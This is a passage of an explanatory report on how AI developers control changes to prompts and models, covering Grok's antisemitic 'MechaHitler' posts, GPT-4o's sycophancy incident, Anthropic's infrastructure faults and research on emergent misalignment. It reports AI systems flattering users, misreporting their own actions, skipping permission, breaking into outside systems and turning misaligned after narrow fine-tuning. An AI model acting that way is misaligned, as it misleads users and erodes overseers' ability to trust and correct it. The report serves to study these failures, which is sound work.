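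Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial in May. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) groups this with the South Africa answers and reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. That explanation is harder to accept for the Holocaust answer, because xAI had described the modification as an instruction about one political topic. The altered text may have been broader than xAI described, or an approved instruction may have contributed.

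The approved prompt encouraged doubt. *The Verge*'s report on the first published prompts, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, quotes an instruction that Grok is "extremely skeptical". In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, describes an update from about May that warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Such instructions could make a model question settled history, but researchers would need the altered prompt and the May version of the model to test this.

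### Two prompt changes in July

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", after weeks of complaining that it repeated the views of established media. Within days, xAI's published prompt instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. PolitiFact dates the edit to the holiday weekend, and Hansen to Monday 7 July. The edit matched Musk's stated aims and xAI published it, and nothing suggests that anyone bypassed a review.

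On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, and thanked X's users for helping identify the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI also paused Grok's replies and, late that day, deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction from the public prompt. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out the deletion on Bluesky and suggested that the instruction had caused the posts.

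xAI gave a different cause four days later. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions. Upstream code prepares the input before it reaches the model. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 PM on Tuesday. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model itself. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

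One of the revived instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find it anywhere in the repository's history. It is easy to confuse with the instruction that xAI deleted in public, but the two reached Grok by different routes:

| | "Politically incorrect" instruction | Deprecated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached Grok | Edit to the published prompt | Update to upstream code |
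| Visible in the repository | Yes | Not the one Willison looked for |
| Apparently intended | Yes | The code update was, but its effect on the prompt was not |
| How xAI removed it | Public deletion on 8 July | Removal of the old code |

The timing cannot show which text did more harm, because both were in use that Tuesday and both stopped applying within hours of each other. xAI could have separated their effects by testing the same model on the same X posts with each text alone, with both, and with neither. Outsiders could have tested the public instruction, but they did not have the full set of deprecated instructions.

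On 9 July Musk gave his own explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the trained model underneath. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that companies initially train such models on unfiltered online text, and that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. These explanations are compatible with xAI's, because a code update can trigger behaviour that the training data made likely.

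The Decoder found that the prompt for Grok 4, a new model, still allowed well-supported "politically incorrect" statements after xAI had removed similar wording from Grok 3's prompt. xAI may have had a reason to treat the models differently, but an impact analysis would have involved searching every prompt for the wording and recording that reason.

xAI handled a smaller correction more openly a few days later. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked for Musk's opinion. xAI explained both faults and edited the prompt. Willison (2025) linked to the public commit, which added a requirement that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". In this case outsiders could read the problem, the new wording and the date of the change.

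### The repository after July

Neowin (2025) called xAI the first frontier AI company to publish its system prompts, although Anthropic had done so since August 2024. xAI's repository covered some text that other developers keep hidden. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, included *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) in a scorecard. That indicator lists prompts for Grok 4 on X and grok.com, Grok 3, the reply bot and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI places ahead of API customers' own prompts.

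The list doesn't include Grok's personas, which are characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media reported on persona prompts that Grok had exposed, one of which included the line "You are a crazy conspiracist". Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, has no separate entry. Willison relayed a user's report that the model refused to reveal its prompt, then added that a display fault might explain the refusal.

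Updates to the repository appear to have stopped. On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The company was still using GitHub, where it had updated the public code for its programming tool and for X's recommendation algorithm on 10 September 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates the prompts' last update to December 2025, but by either account they had gone more than eight months without an update by 23 September.

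xAI probably changed Grok's prompts during that time without publishing the changes. In July 2025, it edited the public prompts at least three times in about ten days, adding the "politically incorrect" instruction, deleting it and then correcting Grok 4.

In March 2026, X was urgently investigating hateful posts that Grok had produced in response to users, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, doesn't mention a prompt change. The repository contained nothing from the preceding two months, so the public couldn't use it to rule one out.

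The 2026 index credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, but Willison wrote that year that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to publish the prompts of its chat products. Willison's account is more accurate for 2026, although xAI's older prompts are still public in its repository. The index defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping version histories and explaining the main decisions.

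### What xAI put in writing

xAI made its May promises in a post on X. In the Risk Management Framework it issued that August, xAI (2025) treats system prompts as a safeguard. The prompts give Grok high-priority instructions to refuse dangerous requests, and direct it not to deceive users. An unauthorised edit could therefore disable a protection on which the company relies.

The safeguards section of xAI's framework does not set out a procedure for changing a prompt. The information security section covers the theft of model information and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it doesn't deal with an insider who edits a prompt. The list of things xAI "may publish" includes its adherence to the framework, benchmark results, measures of its own use of AI and staff surveys, but not prompts.

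The framework's two numerical thresholds would not have caught the July posts either, because a prompt could meet both and still produce antisemitic replies. One required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

xAI has since replaced the document with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, whose latest known version xAI (2026) dated 30 June. It still organises risks by model behaviours such as deception. The company has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that chapter, signatories include the system prompt in their report on a model, which is separate from any legal duty to re-evaluate the model after a prompt change.

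### How four controls would have acted

A preventive control stops a bad change before it reaches users, and a detective control reveals one that has already happened. Software teams commonly use the following four, of which the first three are preventive:

- A protected branch is the official copy of a file, which nobody can edit directly. Changes enter only through a request that meets set conditions.
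- Two-person approval is one such condition: someone other than the author has to accept the change.
- Deployment only from the reviewed copy means that the live system loads its prompt from the protected branch and accepts text from nowhere else.
- Hash comparison checks the hash of the running prompt against that of the approved version.

Their effect depends on how the change reached Grok:

| Control | February and May edits | July "politically incorrect" instruction | July deprecated instructions |
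|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Stops a direct edit to the official copy | Allows it after review | No effect if the text was in code elsewhere |
| Two-person approval | Stops someone acting alone | Probably allows it | Helps only if the reviewer sees that the code revives old text |
| Deployment only from the reviewed copy | Stops an edit made on the live system | Allows it | Stops them if the rule covers every part of the prompt |
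| Hash comparison | Reveals the edit at the next check | Finds no difference | Reveals them if it covers every part of the prompt |

The first two controls protect the official copy, but someone with access to the live system could still change the prompt in production without touching that copy. Allowing only the reviewed copy to be deployed prevents this. xAI did not explain how the person in May circumvented the review, so outsiders cannot tell which control failed or was missing.

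Suppose xAI had compared the running prompt's hash with the approved prompt's hash every five minutes in May. The approved prompt's hash begins a41c. At 3:15, someone changes a sentence on the live system, and the running prompt's hash now begins 9e07. The next check, no later than 3:20, detects the mismatch and restores the approved copy or switches off the bot. Grok could still have given bad answers in those five minutes. Checking any new text before loading it would make the control preventive.

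To catch the July fault, the comparison would have to cover more than one file. Software assembles Grok's input from fixed instructions, the date and the posts it is answering, so the complete text differs every time. The system could instead hash each fixed block and reject any that isn't on an approved list. The list would have to contain only current versions, because someone may have approved the deprecated instructions in the past, and the check would accept them again if their hashes were still listed.

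The four controls would have stopped the "politically incorrect" instruction only if a reviewer had objected, and the reviewers worked for Musk, who wanted Grok to change and sometimes worked on its prompt himself. IEC 61508 addresses this problem with an independent assessor who judges the work from outside the project. The edit also needed a behavioural test. Staff could have run the old and new prompts on a few hundred real X threads, including some in which users were trying to provoke the bot, and compared the replies.

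A company also needs a quick way to respond when a bot is posting hate speech in public. If every edit must wait for full review, staff will look for ways to avoid the review. An emergency procedure could let one person restore an earlier approved prompt or pause the bot, while still requiring a second person to approve new wording. xAI paused Grok's replies on 8 July, a step that could not introduce a new faulty instruction.

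The monitoring team that xAI promised in May was a detective control over Grok's answers. By xAI's account, the faulty code ran for 16 hours in July. That period began with the code update, not Grok's first antisemitic post, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone noticed the posts. xAI credited users with helping it identify the problem. The monitoring team may not have been in place, may have missed the posts or may have lacked the authority to stop the bot.

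### What publication adds

Publication let people outside xAI read the July instruction, see when the company deleted it and quote both versions. It also creates a record that staff cannot quietly rewrite once others have copied it. Someone planning a slanted edit might hesitate if they expect journalists to read it. Without a published history to search, Willison could not have shown that a revived instruction was missing from the repository.

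Publishing the prompt would not have protected the person who asked Grok about baseball. Readers of a published prompt can see how its text changed, but not what effects the change had, who approved it or whether it contributed to a particular answer. Reichlin-Melnick had good reason to suspect the deleted instruction, but xAI later blamed other text, which he could not have seen.

xAI also updated the repository by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate for the job" in July 2025 and urged the company to publish new prompts automatically when it deployed them. The direction of copying matters. If software publishes the reviewed copy, an edit made directly on the live system never appears. If it publishes what the live system is using, the May edit would have become public within minutes, even though it had bypassed review.

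Readers would still have to trust xAI's software to report the prompt in use accurately. Users can partly check this by asking Grok for its prompt, as long as xAI keeps to Babuschkin's policy of not protecting prompts from disclosure. If many people got the same sentence from Grok on the same day and it was missing from the repository, that would be good evidence of an unpublished change.

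## Incident reports on approved changes that went wrong

xAI says the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed the company's review. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have reported failures in which staff followed procedure and users still got a worse product. Their reports are the most detailed public descriptions of how AI developers test a change before release.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

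OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In the release note, OpenAI mentioned memory, science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honest advice. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

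OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes both the training and the review. Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

To make such an update, OpenAI trains an existing model on good answers and then has it write replies. Several reward signals score each reply on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main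 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a job to sell home-made candles. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes each move 15 percent of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

| Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
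|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% (either change alone) | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 30% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With either change alone, training still favours the candid reply, but with both it favours flattery. Similarly, the pressure vessel's higher trip threshold and slower valve were each safe alone but unsafe together.

The combined model mostly did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Results were also mostly good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. But the A/B test largely measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers users liked, so the test was a poor check on the signal's side effects. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users.

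OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Tracing each requirement to its tests would have exposed this gap, even if nobody had predicted what the update would do.

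OpenAI launched the update after good test results, despite testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen enough feedback to edit the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was quicker than the rollback, but OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy and does not explain how it checked the new wording.

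### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert impressions, improve its tests of adherence to the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to let some users test early versions "in some cases", which is too vague to verify.

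The best evidence on blocking a release is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at telling users what it had done and at asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, according to Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*. This time, OpenAI let a behaviour problem outweigh an improvement elsewhere. But it was facing a backlash over agents that had broken into outside systems, so the decision is weaker evidence of how it would treat a subtler fault such as flattery.

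A month later, OpenAI released an update with known regressions. On 29 October it made GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, briefer and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, Infobae reports. Its scores on OpenAI's health tests also fell:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
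|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97. If the older score was equally uncertain, the fall is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI had promised only to consider such regressions, so it could still release an update that had one, and it may have decided that the new style justified the lower score. It published the results on the day of the update, disclosing far more than it did in April 2025. But Infobae also reports that the news site Mixed found no comparative results on flattery in OpenAI's release note, so readers of the note could not tell how well the update had achieved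 its purpose.

OpenAI appears to have measured sycophancy in some form since 2025. Felesteen's *إنهاء سلوك "المجاملة المفرطة".. خطوة لإعادة ضبط "تشات جي بي تي* reports that sycophantic replies fell by more than two thirds in evaluations of GPT-5. The article is a secondary account and does not describe the test or whether a bad score could have stopped a release. OpenAI published its 596-prompt test of adherence to the Model Spec in March 2026, ten months after the promise.

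OpenAI was slower to keep its promise about announcements. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode listed known limitations, including odd sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But five notes on changes to the Instant models between January and May 2026 describe improvements in style or tone without listing any known behavioural limitations. System cards, the reports on safety tests that OpenAI had mainly issued for big launches, later supplied some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out 24 days after the update it covers. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) accompanied a ChatGPT update on the day of release. That card identifies versions by month because ChatGPT was using August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while other OpenAI products still ran July versions with the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)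 lists tests on topics including hallucination, mental health and deception of users.

### A fault that outlasted its cause

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities. One of these, Nerdy, led to a new fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward signal meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies.

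OpenAI looked into this at the time but was not alarmed. It traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and the habit grew. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward signal also gave higher scores to replies with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

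The habit spread beyond Nerdy because OpenAI reused some of the model's replies as training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and learned the habit too. Staff then added the instruction about goblins to Codex's prompt. The habit did little harm, but the case shows that rolling back a change to training doesn't remove its effects from models and data since built on the result.

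### Settings and infrastructure faults

OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking setting in January 2026 was a simpler fault because it involved no training. It lasted 25 days. On 3 February, the day before the fix, the company made a further reduction to the Standard setting. OpenAI's release notes included none of this until the day of the fix, and they don't cover how or when staff found the mistake.

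Anthropic had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025, none of which involved a new model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) dates the first to 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

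The second fault was an incorrect setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused Claude to sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third began in August 2025, when engineers changed the software that narrows Claude's choice of next token to the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that this software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and had added a workaround. The August change fixed what engineers believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the fast approximate method of finding the candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August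 as the date of the change.

An impact analysis would have had to cover the workaround's other effects, which nobody at Anthropic knew about. The fault was hard to find by testing because it came and went with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. The company switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect the damage. A rare routing fault also has little effect on an average score. If 8 in every 1,000 answers go to the wrong server and all 8 are wrong as a result, the score falls by 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users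 had encountered the problem.

The company also lacked a clear way to match complaints to recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Status accounting that included routine changes would have given investigators a short list of possible causes.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on its live systems. Seven months later it published another report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which described faults in the software around the model. Willison (2026) observed that two months of complaints about Claude Code turned out to have real causes.

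On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic notified users of the change within the product, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

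The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

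The third change, released on 16 April with Claude Opus 4.7, was a prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

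The 2025 improvements may have helped with part of this investigation, since Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Those improvements did not cover Claude Code's own software and prompt around the model. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually releasing any change that could reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version.

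### Failed controls and time to repair

The table shows the days from the start of each change to its reversal or repair. For the routing fault, the count ends on the day Anthropic first deployed the fix, which took another 12 days to reach all of its own platform. The last column names the control whose failure best explains each case.

| Change | How it came to light | Days to rollback or fix | Main failed control |
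|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals, within 3 days | 5 | Missing hazard in the impact analysis |
| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | Automated monitoring, within a week | Under 7 | Insufficient regression tests |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Not stated | 25 | Unintended configuration change |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | User reports, leading to an investigation by late August | 30 | Slow detection of an unintended configuration change |
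| Claude's stray characters, August 2025 | Not stated | 8 | Unintended configuration change |
| Claude's token selection, August 2025 | Faults seen in Haiku 3.5, then user reports about Opus 3 | 9 to 18, depending on the model | Missing hazard in the impact analysis |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | User reports, soon after release | 34 | None of the four |
| Claude Code deleted reasoning, March 2026 | User reports, with over a week to confirm the cause | 15 | Insufficient regression tests |
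| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Wider tests during an investigation | 4 | Insufficient regression tests |

The reasoning-effort change does not fit any of the four categories. Anthropic had identified and measured the likely harm but misjudged how much users would mind. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, though a trial with some users might have. The GPT-4o launch was also partly a failure of judgement, because testers had given a warning, though a vague one.

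The three quickest repairs were quick for different reasons. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users, staff were already investigating Claude Code when they tested the length limit, and OpenAI's monitoring detected o4-mini's extra content flags. These flags were presumably messages that automated filters had marked as possible violations, but OpenAI doesn't specify the kind of content or the size of the increase. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses, and if the new replies were longer, some of the extra flags could have come from the filters checking more text. OpenAI rolled the model back without publicly saying whether this was the case, which was reasonable because the old version was available and staff could study the new one after withdrawing it. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Sonnet 4, reversing the token-selection change although it could not reproduce the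 fault in that model.

The slowest repairs involved settings and routing. A change to thinking time makes answers somewhat worse, which is harder to notice than Thai characters in an English sentence, and users who do notice may blame their own question. But a check against the approved value would have caught OpenAI's error, so the 25 days it took to repair are harder to excuse than the time Anthropic spent on a fault that disappeared when observed.

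### How far to trust the developers' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to disclose in these reports. Their admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, and users had already complained about most of these problems. Their explanations of the causes are harder to check without access to the code and logs. In a 2026 report, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models, but also that it had lowered the default effort knowing the results would be slightly worse. Both statements can be true if "model" means only the weights, but the results a Claude Code user gets depend on the settings as well.

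Records made during an incident are a partial check on later reports. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of posts on Anthropic's status page, confirms that the company linked the token-selection fault to Opus 3 on 12 September. In another post that day, Anthropic wrote that it saw no ongoing issues, but it later reported that the routing fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September.

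Most of the reports also omit how many people were affected. Anthropic gave shares of traffic for the routing fault but not for the Claude Code changes, and OpenAI gave none for GPT-4o, o4-mini or GPT-5.2. Neither company has published how many changes it made without trouble over the same period, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The table would also not include a fault that made answers slightly worse for a small group if neither users nor staff noticed it.

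## Experiments on how far a small change spreads and whether it can be detected

Incident reports cover only the faults that someone noticed. In an experiment, a researcher can change one item, keep the rest fixed and count every answer that differs, including those no user would have reported. Such experiments also show whether a developer can limit retesting after a change, as the pressure vessel's engineers did.

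### Small edits to a prompt

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, for example by writing a label in capitals or replacing a space with a line break. They tried ten equivalent layouts for each of 53 classification tasks and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The best layout for one model was often not the best for another.

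Those models are now old, but newer ones also react to details that should not matter. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt of nine open models, using dates throughout 2024 and questions whose answers do not depend on the date. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on school mathematics. A date that helped one model was about as likely to hurt another, so no date was better in general.

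The gap between the best and worst dates in a year exaggerates the usual effect of the date. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78 percent of the average score. Scores varied by the same amount across six wordings of the system prompt. The hidden date that OpenAI supplies also affected GPT-5.1. Its scores on one test varied by up to 4 points over a week, although two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. An operator who tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday could therefore mistake the effect of the date for the effect of the edit.

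An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models and compared the results question by question. The table shows some of their findings.

| Test and model | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
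| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Instruction following, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Protecting private data, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |

On the hearsay test, GPT-4o-mini gave one fewer correct answer overall, but 17 of its 49 answers changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 could revise a prompt up to three times, so a one-sentence edit might change fewer answers. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people revised prompts by hand, and the model's outcome changed on an average of 3.25 or 4.25 of 20 new questions, depending on the tool they used. Four participants' revisions changed no outcomes.

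Mitra and Mahmud's revised prompts gained 7.9 points on average on the questions used to select them, but only 5.2 on new questions. A clinic that keeps editing its telephone assistant's prompt until the assistant passes every recorded question will also overestimate the improvement. It needs a second set of questions that nobody consults while editing.

An edit can also have too little effect. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that models often ignored subtle changes to a programming task and returned the familiar solution, even when the new task required a different one. Testing after a prompt edit therefore has to confirm the intended change as well as look for unintended ones.

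### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6 percent rate is a better guide to how far the behaviour had spread.

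Betley and colleagues then trained models on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. This is a problem for impact analysis, because a reviewer who examined only the code would find the same flaws in both sets of training data. The sets differed in what the surrounding text implied about why someone had written the code.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its honesty score on MASK, the test of lying under pressure, from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes that the measured rate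 can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20 percent and 40.7 percent figures are therefore not directly comparable.

These researchers chose harmful training data, so their rates don't estimate the risk of a routine update. Training on harmless data also affects unrelated tasks, although the effects may be small. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on programming examples and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data, a statistical test could detect the change from these continuations more than half the time. The test detected a difference in the replies but didn't measure whether they were worse.

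The form of a test can determine whether it finds a side effect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after researchers had edited specific facts stored in its weights. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers found almost no change in the model's personality. A search through its longer replies found that it often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, topics that matched the edited facts. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

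Developers may be able to predict some of this spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in one Qwen model, removing a pattern of internal activity throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding the pattern to the model without that training produced misaligned answers. If similar methods work on other models, developers could use them to decide what to test first. The evidence is too limited to justify skipping the remaining tests, especially since researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread.

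### Upgrades that break working answers

The negative flip rate is the share of all test questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured it for several open models, fine-tuning the old and new versions for the same task before comparing them. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose from 72.74 to 72.91 percent. The negative flip rate was 10.27 percent. For 10,000 questions, those percentages would give these results:

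| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 6,247 | 1,027 |
| Old version wrong | 1,044 | 1,682 |

The new version gives 17 more correct answers than the old one overall, but it gets 1,027 wrong that the old version got right, about one in seven of the old version's correct answers. A business that depends on those answers would see the upgrade as a fault. Some of the changes may come from random variation in fine-tuning, which a developer could measure by training the same version twice.

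Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when the two versions were close in accuracy. Microsoft's Phi 2 scored about 8 points higher than Phi 1.5 on the same test, and the negative flip rate was only 3.09 percent. So a developer can't assume that an update with almost the same average score will have little effect on its customers.

They also proposed training the new version further to reduce the damage. When the new version predicts the wrong next piece of text, this training pulls it towards the old version's prediction. Otherwise, the training pulls it towards the ordinary upgrade's prediction. For the Llama upgrade, this reduced the negative flip rate to 6.10 percent and raised accuracy to 79.53 percent. The method worked poorly when the old version was weak. On a mathematics test, it lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy from 30.02 to 26.99 percent and barely reduced negative flips.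 The method could also pass on the old version's biases.

Commercial models behave similarly. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues on how updates to hosted models affected toxic comment detection. In 87.9 percent of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

### Regression tests when answers vary

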